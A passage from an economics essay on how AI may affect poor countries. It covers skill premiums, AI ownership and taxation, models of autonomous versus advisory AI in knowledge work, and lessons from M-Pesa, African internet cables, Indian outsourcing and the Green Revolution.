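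If the premium does fall, education will raise earnings less. In the first example, a skilled worker starts out earning 4.6 times as much as an unskilled one. With 18 units of AI, the ratio is 2.3, and with 64 the advantage is gone. A family that would have borrowed to keep a daughter in school might send her to work instead. The family also has to guess the premium a decade ahead, because a child who starts secondary school in 2027 would leave university in about 2037.

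Some of this would be sensible. If AI can do routine bookkeeping, a poor country can spend less on training bookkeepers. But people need to read well to use most AI, and somebody has to notice when it is wrong. Schooling also has benefits that don't show up in wages, such as helping parents follow medical instructions. To keep those benefits, a government might have to pay for more of the schooling itself while collecting less income tax from well-paid professionals.

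AI could help poor countries by reducing the emigration of professionals. In the trade model, doctors would earn the same anywhere, so the model can't explain why they leave. Suppose a Nigerian accountant could earn $8,000 at home or $48,000 in Britain. If AI halved both salaries, the gain from moving would fall from $40,000 to $20,000, while visas, exams and separation from family would be no easier. Nigeria would keep more of its accountants but lose the money they would have sent home.

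### Where the chips and models are

AI's owners are concentrated in a few countries. According to Hoque's *How AI could widen the global economic divide*, Africa has less than 1% of the world's data-centre capacity, and India has 3% despite having nearly a fifth of the world's people. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, divide the world into a "Compute North" of countries that host the advanced chips and have legal authority over them, and a "Compute South" that rents them. Model companies are similarly concentrated. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI are American, DeepSeek and Alibaba are Chinese, Mistral is French, and G42 is from the United Arab Emirates.

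China complicates the division between North and South. The United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* reports that China holds nearly 70% of the world's AI patents. Patents are a poor measure of profit, but China is still a middle-income country with a large stake in AI. The South's share of AI could therefore reach the threshold in the model even if a low-income country such as Burundi owned none of it.

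AI hardware exports also give some middle-income countries a stake. *Don't expect the rising tide of AI to lift all boats* (Rowley, July 2026) contrasts economies tied to high-tech supply chains, which may do well, with much of the rest of the world. In October, IMF head Kristalina Georgieva similarly warned that the AI boom was leaving some nations behind (*AI 'widening economic inequality', IMF boss warns*, The Jakarta Post, 2026).

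The World Bank finds that even in countries that export AI hardware, only a few firms capture much of the value. A factory that assembles servers for a fixed fee earns the same per server however much the AI inside is worth. The Global Developments essay also applies this reasoning to data centres. A host country receives rent and payment for electricity, which depend little on how valuable AI becomes, while the profits on chips and models go to foreign owners. Many low-income countries have even less to offer, although developing countries do mine several of the minerals that AI hardware needs.

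Open models may help these countries more than ownership would. If a shopkeeper can get her stock planning from an open model for $1 of computing, no company can charge her $30 for the same advice. She keeps the gain, although neither she nor her country owns any part of the model. Open models offer less protection from high prices for the newest capabilities, where they lag, and that protection could fade if companies release fewer models openly. Open models also need chips, and Athey and Scott Morton note that Nvidia dominates the market for advanced ones.

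### Access that a foreign government can interrupt

A country that relies on foreign AI can lose access to it through no fault of its own. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models became available again on 1 July. A foreign tax office whose audits depended on them would have gone 19 days without them or had to adapt its systems quickly to another company's model.

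Many governments are now acting on this risk. In *AI Geopolitics and the Strategic Bargaining Position of the Global South*, Evans (2026) finds that "AI sovereignty", a country's control over the AI it depends on, has moved from rhetoric to policy.

An interruption in AI service would do more harm in a country where the skill premium had already collapsed. If young people had stopped studying accounting because AI made it pay poorly, few people could take over when the service stopped. A copy of an open model on computers inside the country is a cheap safeguard, since no foreign company can withdraw it. The local model may be less capable than the lost service, and buying more chips could still require a foreign government's permission.

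### Buying a share, asking for one, or taxing AI

The essay recommends that low-income countries build and own whatever part of the AI supply chain they can, as long as that part becomes more valuable as AI does. They don't need to make their own models.

A government could also buy shares in AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). For a poor country, the sums are small. Suppose a country of 20 million people with an average income of $1,000 invests 1% of its output every year and earns a return of 10%. After ten years it would have about $3.2 billion, or $160 per person, which would yield $16 each a year. The $2 billion it invested could have built clinics and power lines instead. AI shares may also already be so expensive that they earn no more than other shares.

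Countries that already have successful AI companies can do more. South Korea's presidential policy chief has suggested an "AI dividend" that would let citizens share the gains of the country's AI and chip industries, which include Samsung and SK Hynix. The National (2026) describes the resulting debate as more about ownership than redistribution. Such a dividend would go to Koreans, and Malawi has no comparable company to fund one of its own.

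Poor countries could instead receive a share of the profits from abroad. Under a "windfall clause", AI companies promise to give away part of their profits if these become extraordinarily large. Governments could also transfer tax revenue. In the example with 64 units of AI, the North would have to hand over about 22% of its income to restore the old ratio. The United Nations' target for foreign aid is 0.7% of national income, and most donors miss it. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* notes that large, lasting transfers from rich to poor countries have little precedent. Unlike Americans, people in Malawi can't use US elections to demand a share of AI's gains.

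A tax on AI use would not depend on foreign generosity. Irwin and colleagues propose that governments tax tokens, the small pieces of text by which companies usually measure and bill for a model's work. At a rate of 10%, a provider that billed a Kenyan user $1 would owe Kenya 10 cents, even if the data centre was in Virginia. A corporate profit tax would be easier to avoid, since companies can record their profits in low-tax countries. The token tax would apply only to final users and to providers above a certain revenue, to avoid burdening small local firms.

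Cloud companies, which run the models, would check the number of tokens. If they couldn't, tax officials would charge a standard amount for each type of model or, as a last resort, inspect the provider's systems. The first two methods have unsolved technical problems. The same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others, so Irwin and colleagues want separate rates to avoid penalising speakers of those languages. Companies could escape the tax by running open models on their own machines.

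The politics may be harder than the auditing. When European countries taxed digital services, the United States threatened retaliatory tariffs. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act in groups, and cite the European Union's data protection law as an example of rules that survived American opposition. Even together, a few low-income countries would have much less buying power than Europe.

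The tax could also fall on the wrong people. A provider with large profits might absorb part of it, but one that sells close to cost would pass nearly all of it on to users. In the earlier example, a country's 150 million AI consultations cost $5.3 million in January 2027. A 10% tax on them would raise $530,000 a year, and the health service might pay most of it.

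## Whether autonomous AI helps or displaces less-trained workers

Björkegren suggests that a carpenter who can't afford a marketing specialist could gain more from AI that does the specialist's whole job than from AI that only assists. Ide and Talamàs (2025) reach almost the opposite conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*. In their model, autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, while AI that only gives advice mainly benefits the least knowledgeable.

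The effect of autonomous AI on workers depends largely on what they sell. The workers in the model sell their knowledge, so a machine with the same knowledge competes with them. It doesn't compete in the same way with the carpenter, who sells chairs.

### Passing on the hard problems

The model is a knowledge hierarchy, a type introduced by the economist Luis Garicano in 2000. Every job brings a problem, and the problems are spread evenly in difficulty from 0 to 1. A person with knowledge z can solve problems up to difficulty z, so someone with knowledge 0.5 finishes half of her jobs alone. A job produces one unit of output if it is finished and nothing otherwise.

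She can take the problems she can't solve to someone who knows more. Ide and Talamàs call the people who do the routine jobs "workers" and the people who answer their questions "solvers". Each question takes up a fraction h of a solver's time, whether or not she knows the answer. Since a worker gets stuck on a share 1 − z of her jobs, one solver has time for:

number of workers = 1 ÷ (h × (1 − z))

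If the workers' knowledge is 0.5 and each question takes 0.2 of the solver's time, one solver can support 1 ÷ (0.2 × 0.5) = 10 workers. If the solver's knowledge is 0.9, the team finishes 90% of its ten jobs and produces 9. If all eleven people worked alone, the ten workers would produce 5 and the solver 0.9, for a total of 5.9.

The extra output comes from keeping the expert away from easy jobs. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described his own work this way in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

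Competition between firms determines how the team splits its output. If each worker earns 0.6, the solver earns the remaining 3, and everyone earns more than they would alone.

### AI as an adviser and as a colleague

The next case adds AI with knowledge 0.9 that can only give advice. Ide and Talamàs assume there is more computing power than people have time to use, so some of it stands idle and its price falls to zero. Each worker gets free advice, finishes 90% of her jobs and keeps the whole 0.9. The human solver has nothing to add, so she works alone, and her pay falls from 3 to 0.9.

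Even a weaker AI adviser would help the workers. If the AI's knowledge were 0.7, they could earn 0.7 by using it, so the human solver would have to pay them at least that much to keep them, and her pay would fall to 2.

Autonomous AI is more expensive because an AI agent can also do jobs by itself. Nobody will rent one out for less than it could produce alone, so an agent with knowledge 0.5 costs 0.5. The solver can raise her pay from 3 to 4 by replacing ten people who earn 0.6 each with ten agents at 0.5 each, so the workers now have to accept 0.5.

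If the agent's knowledge is 0.9, it costs 0.9 to rent, and the ten workers can use one as their solver. Together they produce 9, pay 0.9 for the agent and earn 0.81 each. The human solver again earns only 0.9. But a leading expert with knowledge 0.99 can supervise 50 of these agents, because they rarely need help, and she earns 50 × (0.99 − 0.9) = 4.5.

| | Worker (knowledge 0.5) | Solver (0.9) | Leading expert (0.99) |
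|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No AI | 0.60 | 3.00 | 3.90 |
| AI with knowledge 0.9, advice only | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Autonomous AI with knowledge 0.5 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 4.90 |
| Autonomous AI with knowledge 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 4.50 |

Autonomous AI hurts the workers in this example only when its knowledge is as limited as theirs. When its knowledge matches the solver's, the workers gain, but less than they would from an equally knowledgeable adviser. The entire difference of 0.09 per worker is their share of the agent's rent.

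The full model has people at every level of knowledge, and they change teams when AI arrives. Ide and Talamàs illustrate it with an example in which knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the population and each question takes half a unit of the solver's time. Their equations give the following pay.

| | Least knowledgeable person | Most knowledgeable person |
|---|---:|---:|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 |
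| AI that solves 42.5% of problems, advice only | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| The same AI, autonomous | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| AI that solves 85% of problems, advice only | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| The same AI, autonomous | 0.43 | 2.00 |

The weaker autonomous AI cuts the least knowledgeable person's pay by a quarter. The best solvers switch from helping human teams to supervising AI agents, and some former workers replace them as solvers. The least knowledgeable person's solver could handle 76% of problems before AI, but her new one can handle only 53%. She keeps a slightly larger share of what she produces, but that doesn't make up for the worse help.

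Ide and Talamàs call AI "basic" if it has the knowledge of a pre-AI worker and "advanced" if it has that of a pre-AI solver. In this example, autonomous AI starts to benefit the least knowledgeable people once it can solve about 71% of problems, slightly below the level of the weakest solver. People whose knowledge matches the AI's always lose, because the AI can do the same work. The most knowledgeable people gain until AI can solve every problem, and then they lose too.

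### How well the model explains existing evidence

The model could explain why some studies seem to contradict each other. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an AI assistant made less skilled customer support staff at a large American company much more productive but had little effect on experienced staff. Berger and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, job postings fell for office jobs requiring little knowledge and rose for executives. Ide and Talamàs argue that the assistant acted as an adviser, while employers treated ChatGPT more like a basic colleague.

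That explanation is only partly convincing. In late 2022, ChatGPT could answer questions but could not carry out a project. If employers cut junior jobs because of it, senior workers must have been able to do the junior work themselves with its advice. An AI that only advises can therefore also displace people, depending on who receives the advice. The fall in postings may also have had other causes, including the technology slump described earlier.

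Another weakness is that the model ranks people and AI on a single scale. Real AI may know more pharmacology than a nurse but be worse at noticing that a patient is frightened. With the single scale, autonomous AI always raises total pay. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) allows for several kinds of knowledge and finds that total pay falls when AI improves at things it does worse than people, and rises when it improves at things it already does better. If AI starts out worse at everything and improves gradually, total pay falls before it rises.

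### The same AI in a poorer country

The same AI can be basic in one country and advanced in another. It is more likely to count as advanced where people know less on average, because a person there needs less knowledge to become a solver.

Poor communications have a similar effect. When questions take a long time to answer, each solver can help fewer people, so the economy needs more solvers and must use less knowledgeable ones. In the evenly spread population, the weakest solver can handle 90% of problems if answering a question takes a fifth of a unit of time, but only 76% if it takes half. AI that can handle 85% of problems would therefore count as basic in the first case and advanced in the second.

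This favours Björkegren's view. Autonomous AI that lowers the pay of junior staff in Boston might raise the pay of their counterparts in Maputo, where it would more often take the place of a supervisor. The few people in Maputo with middling expertise, such as an accountant who checks other people's books, would lose out.

However, this comparison treats each country as a separate economy. A bookkeeper in Maputo who works for a client in Lisbon competes with whatever AI the client can use.

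### Teams that cross borders

In *The Impact of AI on Global Knowledge Work* (2025), Ide and Talamàs consider an "Advanced Economy" that, before AI, specialises in solving problems and an "Emerging Economy" that specialises in routine knowledge work. For example, staff in a Manila call centre answer ordinary enquiries and pass difficult ones to specialists in the United States. All the computers that run AI are in the Advanced Economy, but IESE explains that firms in the Emerging Economy can use AI agents as additional workers.

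If AI is basic, the emerging region's most capable people switch from routine work to supervising AI agents. The advanced economy's net exports of problem-solving services fall, and the emerging region might even start exporting them.

In the earlier example, suppose a shift leader in Manila has knowledge 0.65, meaning she can solve 65% of problems. She needs less help than her colleagues, so an American solver with knowledge 0.9 can support 14 people like her and pay each about 0.69. When AI agents with knowledge 0.5 become available, she can rent ten and supervise them. Together they produce 6.5, and she keeps 1.5 after paying 5 for the agents. Her pay more than doubles, but 77% of the team's output goes to the owners of the computers. Pay for her colleagues with knowledge 0.5 falls from 0.6 to 0.5.

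More sophisticated AI strengthens the old pattern of trade. It gives the Advanced Economy many more problem solvers, both human and AI, which raises demand for people to do routine work. Ide and Talamàs therefore expect basic AI to reduce offshoring and sophisticated AI to increase it, which would make basic AI the greater threat to offshore call centres.

It would be risky for the Philippines to rely on that, because the result depends on there always being more worthwhile work than people and AI can do together. In their original model of a single economy, Ide and Talamàs also consider what happens if computing power is so abundant that the work runs out. Everyone who knows less than the AI then becomes unemployed. Customer support may well run out of work sooner than software does, because a company has only so many complaints to answer. The two-region results are also purely theoretical.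 The accompanying *Replication Code* (2025) contains only simulations, with no real trade data.

### Why a national ban would do little

Suppose the Philippines banned autonomous AI but allowed AI that gives advice. American solvers could still rent agents with knowledge 0.5 for 0.5 each, so they would have no reason to pay a Manila worker with the same knowledge more than that. The ban would not restore the old wage of 0.6, but it would stop the shift leader from renting agents. She could supervise people instead, though there might not be enough workers if many others wanted to do the same.

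Ide and Talamàs find the same pattern in their two-region model, where banning autonomous AI in the emerging region alone does little for lower-skilled workers and harms the region's most knowledgeable people. A worldwide restriction would shift AI's benefits towards lower-skilled workers but reduce output. Only the countries that host the computers running AI can regulate its autonomy effectively, so the Philippines would need the United States to act.

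A worldwide restriction would help the call-centre worker but hurt the carpenter. The carpenter would still get a marketing plan, but she would have to contact the customers and place the advertisements herself. In a country with many carpenters and few call centres, the restriction could do more harm than good.

### People who were never in such a team

Most people in low-income countries farm or run tiny businesses, so they don't belong to a firm with workers and solvers. In the model, nobody who worked alone before AI can become poorer, because they can keep working alone and earn the same amount. Only people who earned more in a team than they could alone can lose income.

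A village with no expert stands to gain more from autonomous AI than an office that has one. Ten people with knowledge 0.5 and no expert earn 0.5 each. If they rent an autonomous agent with knowledge 0.9, they earn 0.81 each, and no human expert loses income. This example falls outside the model, in which every population includes people at every level of knowledge.

These results are encouraging for the carpenter, but they rest on assumptions that suit an office better than a workshop or a farm:

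- **Prices stay the same.** A trader's income can't fall in the model when her competitors improve. In a real market, a rival with a better AI agent might take her customers.
- **Knowledge is the only thing missing.** A correct answer always leads to a finished job, as if expertise were always the binding constraint.
- **Mistakes are harmless.** A problem that defeats the AI simply produces nothing. A nurse who follows a wrong dosage can injure a patient.

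The last assumption affects how much human oversight matters. Fifty agents with knowledge 0.9 finish 45 of 50 jobs by themselves. An expert with knowledge 0.99 would raise that to 49.5, only 10% more, so a country without such experts would lose little. But if each of the five failures did as much harm as nine successes did good, the failures would cancel out the successes. Björkegren's worry that only wealthier developing countries have enough experts to oversee AI is therefore much more serious in medicine than in chair marketing.

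Rent is another obstacle. In the example, the village could afford its agent because a finished job was worth the same everywhere. If a job in the village were worth only a tenth as much as one in London, the agent would add 0.4 to the village's output but still cost 0.9 to rent, so its owner would rent it to someone in London.

The fall in AI prices described earlier suggests that poor users won't be priced out for long. If the rent fell 13-fold in a year, the agent would cost about 0.07, well below the 0.4 it adds. Ide and Talamàs note that a weaker AI can remain in use alongside the best one if it needs much less computing power, so an older, cheaper agent may be enough for the carpenter.

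Newer models include some of the work that Ide and Talamàs's model leaves out. *Burning the Bridge* (2026) divides an economy into goods and services for export, local services that can use foreign AI agents, and work that only people can do. Cheaper agents lower the price of local services such as accounting, so residents can buy more even if the country earns less. But the country has to pay for foreign agents with exports. Agents working in export industries can help earn that money, while those in local services only add to the import bill. The model's numerical estimates are for Brazil and Mexico. Burundi exports far less than either and would have more trouble paying.

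*Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) models a typical Latin American economy, in which about half of the work is informal and people can move between formal jobs and informal work such as street trading. It treats AI as imported equipment whose price can change suddenly, and informal work acts as a buffer. A displaced clerk in such a country may find other work quickly, but if many clerks take up street trading, existing traders could earn less. None of these models represents a country where most people farm.

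### How to tell the two views apart

Trials in which AI only advises people can't settle whether autonomous AI helps or displaces less-trained workers, even if their results are good. Ide and Talamàs want researchers to measure AI's autonomy as well as its intelligence, and suggest calling the autonomy measure an "action quotient".

The most useful experiment would randomly assign towns to three groups. Small businesses in the first group would get an AI model that only advises the owners. Those in the second would get the same model, but it would also contact suppliers, keep the accounts and run the advertising. Those in the third would get no AI. The researchers would pay for the AI and record how much the businesses would have been willing to pay for it.

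If owners with little schooling earned more with the autonomous version than with the adviser, Björkegren would be right about people like the carpenter. If the autonomous version mainly helped the best-educated owners, that would support Ide and Talamàs, even if the average business did well.

To test these views, researchers would have to follow whole towns for at least a year, because in Ide and Talamàs's model AI harms people through their wages. A trial with a few dozen traders could show higher profits but miss a nearby bookkeeper who had lost half her clients. If carpenters' incomes rose and bookkeepers' fell, both views would be right about different people. The national effect would then depend largely on how many people are in each group, and low-income countries have far more people like the carpenters.

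Trade records for India and the Philippines would be more informative if they separated routine services from problem-solving. India's exports are growing while its hiring has slowed, which could mean that its engineers are moving into harder work, as Ide and Talamàs expect with basic AI, or that outsourcing firms are selling the same routine services with fewer staff. Unlike export totals, the contracts would show which is happening, because they describe what the client is buying.

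## What earlier technologies did for work in poorer countries

AI agents are too new for anyone to have observed their effect on a poor country's workforce over ten or twenty years, but older technologies have been around that long. Several let poor countries skip a piece of equipment, most famously the landline. Under Development puts landline ownership at less than 2% of adults across much of sub-Saharan Africa. Mobile networks still spread to roughly half of the region's adults within two decades. Skipping a stage of work is rarer. India moved into software and call centres without first building mass industry, but the people who took those jobs were already well educated.

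### Mobile money in Kenya

M-Pesa, which started in Kenya in March 2007, lets people keep money on a mobile phone and send it by text message. A customer hands cash to a local agent, often a shopkeeper, and the amount appears on her phone. She can send it to her mother, who collects the cash from another agent hundreds of kilometres away. By the mid-2010s Kenya had 110,000 agents and only about 2,700 cash machines, so many people who had never had a bank branch used M-Pesa instead.

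Suri and Jack (2016), in *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money*, used surveys that began with 3,000 households in 2008 and ended in 2014. They compared households in the same small district according to how many mobile money agents had opened within a kilometre of each one between 2008 and 2010. The early agents had not favoured places where people were already doing better, so this comparison is fairly close to an experiment. Comparing users with non-users would have told them little, because better-off families might have signed up first.

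Female-headed households that gained six M-Pesa agents nearby consumed 18.5% more per person in 2014 than those that gained none. Their extreme poverty rate was also 9.2 percentage points lower; the average rate in the sample was 43.3%. Scaling these results to the whole country, Suri and Jack estimate that M-Pesa lifted at least 194,000 households, about 2% of Kenya's, out of extreme poverty.

Women's work changed too, though by less. The same difference in access to agents reduced the share of women who mainly farmed by 3.1 percentage points and raised the share in business or retail by 1.8 points, which is about 185,000 women across Kenya. The evidence for the move into business is weaker. When researchers test many outcomes, a few will look significant by chance, and after Suri and Jack corrected for this, only the move out of farming remained significant of these two results. They found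 no change in semi-skilled jobs such as tailor, mechanic or secretary.

Nobody is sure why sending money by phone changes what people do for a living, as MIT News noted when the study appeared. Savings rose, and earlier work by the same researchers had shown that relatives sent more help, and sent it faster, after an illness or a bad harvest. A woman who can count on that help may be more willing to stop growing her own food and open a stall.

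Over a third of the study's households outside Nairobi had dropped out by 2014, and the researchers stopped surveying Nairobi after 2011. The main results barely changed, though, when they looked only at villages where few households had dropped out. Households headed by men saw no extra growth in consumption. Still, the study is good evidence that a simple tool can make poor people less poor. It moved some women out of farming, though probably into small trade rather than knowledge work.

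### Fast internet in Africa

A better precedent for AI would be a technology that created skilled jobs, and for some years fast internet seemed to be one. Between 2009 and 2012, ten undersea cables landed on African coasts and relieved a severe shortage of bandwidth. Hjort and Poulsen (2019), in *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, studied the cables' effect on employment in 12 countries using a difference-in-differences design. They compared employment changes in places very close to a country's main fibre-optic lines, which could use the new capacity, with those in places slightly further away.

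In three sets of surveys, the chance of having a job rose by 2.2, 4.6 and 7.7 percentage points in the connected places. The new jobs were mostly in skilled occupations, yet employment rose among people with little schooling as well as among the better educated. This is close to what optimists hope for from AI, since it suggests that a new tool can help less educated people move into more skilled work.

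The findings have not held up well. Roodman (2024) re-examined the maps in a comment on *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*. Hjort and Poulsen had counted a place as connected if it lay within about 560 metres of a fibre line, and as unconnected if it lay farther away, up to about 11 kilometres. But most Africans get their internet by radio signal from phone masts, which reach much further than 560 metres. In 2012 the continent had 51 million wireless broadband subscriptions and only 2 million wired ones. A fibre line can also run past a village without serving it.

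The survey locations were too imprecise for such a fine distinction. Some surveys gave only the name of a town or district, and one had shifted its coordinates by a kilometre or more to protect people's privacy. In one set of surveys, the places classed as connected had less 3G mobile coverage in 2014 than those classed as unconnected.

Averaged over the three sets of surveys, the original estimated effect on employment was 3.6 percentage points. Correcting the data and locations reduced it to 2.6. When Roodman also drew wider zones, which matched real mobile coverage much better, it fell to about 0.5, with a standard error of 0.7, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about one point to a rise of about two. The apparent growth in night-time light, which Hjort and Poulsen had taken as a sign of economic activity, came mainly from a change of satellite between 2009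 and 2010.

*A (partial) Replication Study of Hjort and Poulsen (2019)* (Sangnier, 2023) had earlier reproduced most of the original results. Sangnier used the original study's own files, so he could confirm its calculations but not its map. Roodman's objection to the map is convincing, but he has not shown that fast internet did nothing for African workers. The data can't rule out a rise of two points, which would be worth having. Even so, the original study is no longer a safe basis for claiming that digital technology brings skilled jobs to people with little schooling.

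### India's move into services

India is the main example of a country that built a large service-export industry without mass manufacturing. More than four million people there work in outsourcing, while factories still provide little more than one job in ten.

India had engineers and English speakers long before it had the technology to sell their work remotely. It opened the first of its Institutes of Technology in 1951, decades before it sold much software abroad, and private engineering colleges multiplied in the southern states from the 1980s. British rule had left English as the main language of higher education. At first, Indian companies mostly flew programmers to their clients in the United States. In the early 1990s, government technology parks began to offer companies satellite links, so more of the work could stay in India. Call centres spread around 2000, as telecommunications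 reform broke up state monopolies and cut the price of international calls. The industry then grew from a few hundred thousand workers to its present size in about two decades.

Cables and satellites let people India had already trained work for clients abroad. India had trained them while much of its population had no schooling, and in the 1991 census almost half of Indians aged seven and over could not read. Its size made this possible. If 1% of a population can do a certain job, that is more than eight million people in the India of 1991 but about 140,000 in today's Burundi. That many people could staff some call centres, but a large foreign client wants a supplier that can hire thousands at short notice.

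The industry may have affected schooling for more people than it employed. *Do IT Service Centers Promote School Enrollment?* (Emily Oster and Bryce Millett Steinberg, 2013) compared enrolment at the same Indian schools before and after a call centre or similar business opened nearby. Enrolment rose by 5.7%. The effect was very local and came entirely from schools that taught in English, which suggests that parents were responding to the jobs and not just to a richer neighbourhood.

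Robert Jensen tested the same idea in an experiment reported in *Do Labor Market Opportunities Affect Young Women's Work and Family Decisions?* (2012). For three years, recruiters visited randomly chosen villages in rural India and helped young women get outsourcing jobs, which hardly anyone there had heard of. Young women in those villages became more likely to work or continue their training, and less likely to marry or have children during the three years.

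In India, education came before the jobs, and the jobs then gave families a reason to pay for more education. Families may lose that reason if AI takes over entry-level work, as the slowdown in hiring by Indian outsourcing firms suggests it might. The country as a whole did not skip a stage, since more than two in five Indian workers still farm. Families that moved from farm work to office work mostly did so over two or three generations of schooling.

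### The Green Revolution

Cost and secrecy don't explain every gap a technology leaves. In the 1960s, plant breeders at international research centres in Mexico and the Philippines developed short, sturdy varieties of wheat and rice that could carry far more grain. Public institutions distributed the seed, and farmers could save part of a harvest to plant the next year. In this respect, the new varieties resembled open AI models.

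*Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) estimates the effects of the Green Revolution in 84 countries. It uses differences in when breeders finished improved varieties of each crop and in how well each country's soil and climate suit that crop. The new varieties raised yields by an estimated 44% between 1965 and 2010. Had the Green Revolution come ten years later, income per person in developing countries would have been an estimated 17% lower in 2010.

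But the seeds needed fertiliser and a reliable supply of water to reach those yields. A farmer with a well and a bank loan could provide both, while a farmer on dry land could not. Farmers on dry land might even end up worse off, because bigger harvests elsewhere pushed down the price of grain. Poor families who bought their food gained from the lower price.

Inequality therefore often rose. In *Did the Green Revolution Concentrate Incomes?* (1995), Donald Freebairn reviewed more than 300 studies and found that about 80% of those that reached a conclusion reported widening inequality, both between farms and between regions. That figure partly reflects who wrote the studies, since Western writers of general essays were more likely to report rising inequality than Asian researchers who had studied particular villages.

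The Green Revolution also changed what farmers needed to know. *Technology and Economic Development* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson, 2026), a survey, includes two studies by Andrew Foster and Mark Rosenzweig that are especially relevant to AI. One found that lack of knowledge slowed the spread of the new seeds in India, but that farmers overcame this by learning from experience and from their neighbours. The other found that the new seeds raised the returns to schooling. A farmer who plants what her parents planted can use their methods, but a new variety requires new decisions about water, timing and fertiliser, and schooling helps with those.

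This evidence suggests that missing knowledge held farmers back only temporarily, while the lack of water on dry land persisted. A modern advisory chatbot might have shortened the learning period by a few seasons. It might also have lowered the returns to schooling by making decisions that only educated farmers could otherwise make well.

Lack of knowledge may not have held back other farmers at all. In western Kenya, Esther Duflo and her colleagues found that many farmers passed up fertiliser that looked profitable, but bought it when offered free delivery for a short time just after the harvest. The discount was small and gave them no new information about farming, but it came when they had money.

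### When a technology arrives and how much people use it

We can't generalize from four cases, but economists have also traced the spread of many technologies across many countries. According to the World Bank, the steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20. AI is spreading faster still. Faster arrival doesn't necessarily mean that poor countries miss less and less of each new technology.

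In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) studied 25 technologies, from spinning machines to the internet, in 139 countries over two centuries. They distinguished between adoption lag and intensity of use. The *adoption lag* is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. The *intensity of use* is how much the country uses the technology in the long run, relative to 17 rich, mostly Western countries, after allowing for the fact that poorer people buy less of everything.

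Suppose a graph shows the number of telephones in use each year in two countries. If the second country's curve has the same shape as the first's but starts 30 years later, the second country has a lag. If its curve levels off at a quarter of the first's height, it has low intensity, and the gap will not close with time.

The next table gives their averages across countries.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag (years) | Average intensity (rich group = 100%) |
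|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83% |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 75% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 48% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47% |

The lags shrink steadily, while intensity is lower for most of the later technologies than for the earliest ones. Because these averages include the rich countries, they understate how far the others trail. In the trend lines that Comin and Mestieri fit to the two groups, the rest of the world trailed the rich group by about 42 years for a technology invented in 1820 and used it 55% as intensively. For one invented in 1983, the delay was only three or four years, but intensity had dropped to about 24% of the rich group's level.

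Electricity reached lower-income countries after about four decades, but 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa still don't have it.

A delay in adopting new technology lowers a country's relative income more when the leading countries are growing faster. Before the Industrial Revolution, Western Europe's income per person grew by about 0.2% a year, so a country 42 years behind was about 8% poorer. Once growth reached 2% a year, the same delay meant an income less than half as high. By the late twentieth century, delays had shrunk to three or four years, which lowered income by only about 7%. But a country that uses every new technology a quarter as much as others stays poor even if each one arrives on the day it is invented.

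In 1820 the average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that in the rest of the world, and by 2000 it was 7.2 times. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimates into a model of economic growth, trends in how late technologies arrived and how intensively they were used accounted for about three quarters of that increase. Late arrival explained much of the widening gap in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use explained much of it in the twentieth.

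This accounting doesn't explain why use diverged. Comin and Mestieri mention possible causes, such as missing roads, scarce credit and interest groups that block a technology, but don't test them. Their "rest of the world" group also includes both South Korea and the poorest countries in Africa, so the typical low-income country has probably fared worse than the group's average.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extended the analysis to 31 technologies, including newer digital ones and renewable energy. It too found that the intensity gap had widened for older technologies, but it found early signs of narrowing for those that appeared after 2000. If the narrowing continues, AI may spread more evenly than cars or telephones did.

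The evidence from these recent technologies is not yet safe to rely on, because their adoption has had little time to level off. For digital technologies, counting devices or connections can also miss large differences in use. A phone counts once whether its owner runs a business on it or only answers calls from relatives. Similarly, two countries with equal numbers of AI users could differ greatly in how much work they hand over to AI.

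### What the successes had in common

M-Pesa succeeded because Kenyans had money to send and no cheap, safe way to send it. South Africa had mobile money before Kenya did, but two large phone companies later closed their services there because running them was expensive and most customers already had bank accounts. A series of experiments with small loans found very limited effects on the incomes of women in poor countries, although many development agencies had thought that these women mainly lacked capital. Suri and Jack suggest that a safe way to manage the money the women already had may have mattered more.

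AI meets this condition only where expert advice or analysis is the main thing missing. That may be true for a shopkeeper who has a year of sales records and doesn't know what to reorder, but it clearly isn't for a clinic with no medicines.

M-Pesa also needed very little training. Customers followed a short menu, and an agent could help with anything harder. AI looks even easier to use, since people can ask questions aloud in ordinary language. But its answers are hard to check, and training still matters for checking them. M-Pesa's customers could tell at once whether a transfer had worked by seeing whether the money had arrived, while a patient may not learn for months that a diagnosis was wrong.

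Finally, most of the benefit stayed with the people who used these tools. M-Pesa charged fees, but its customers kept what they saved and earned, and its Kenyan agents received a share of the revenue. Wheat and rice farmers could replant their own seed without paying anyone. AI users could keep nearly as much of the benefit if competition or open models keep prices low. But AI creates fewer local jobs, because a model in a foreign data centre can reach users without local agents.

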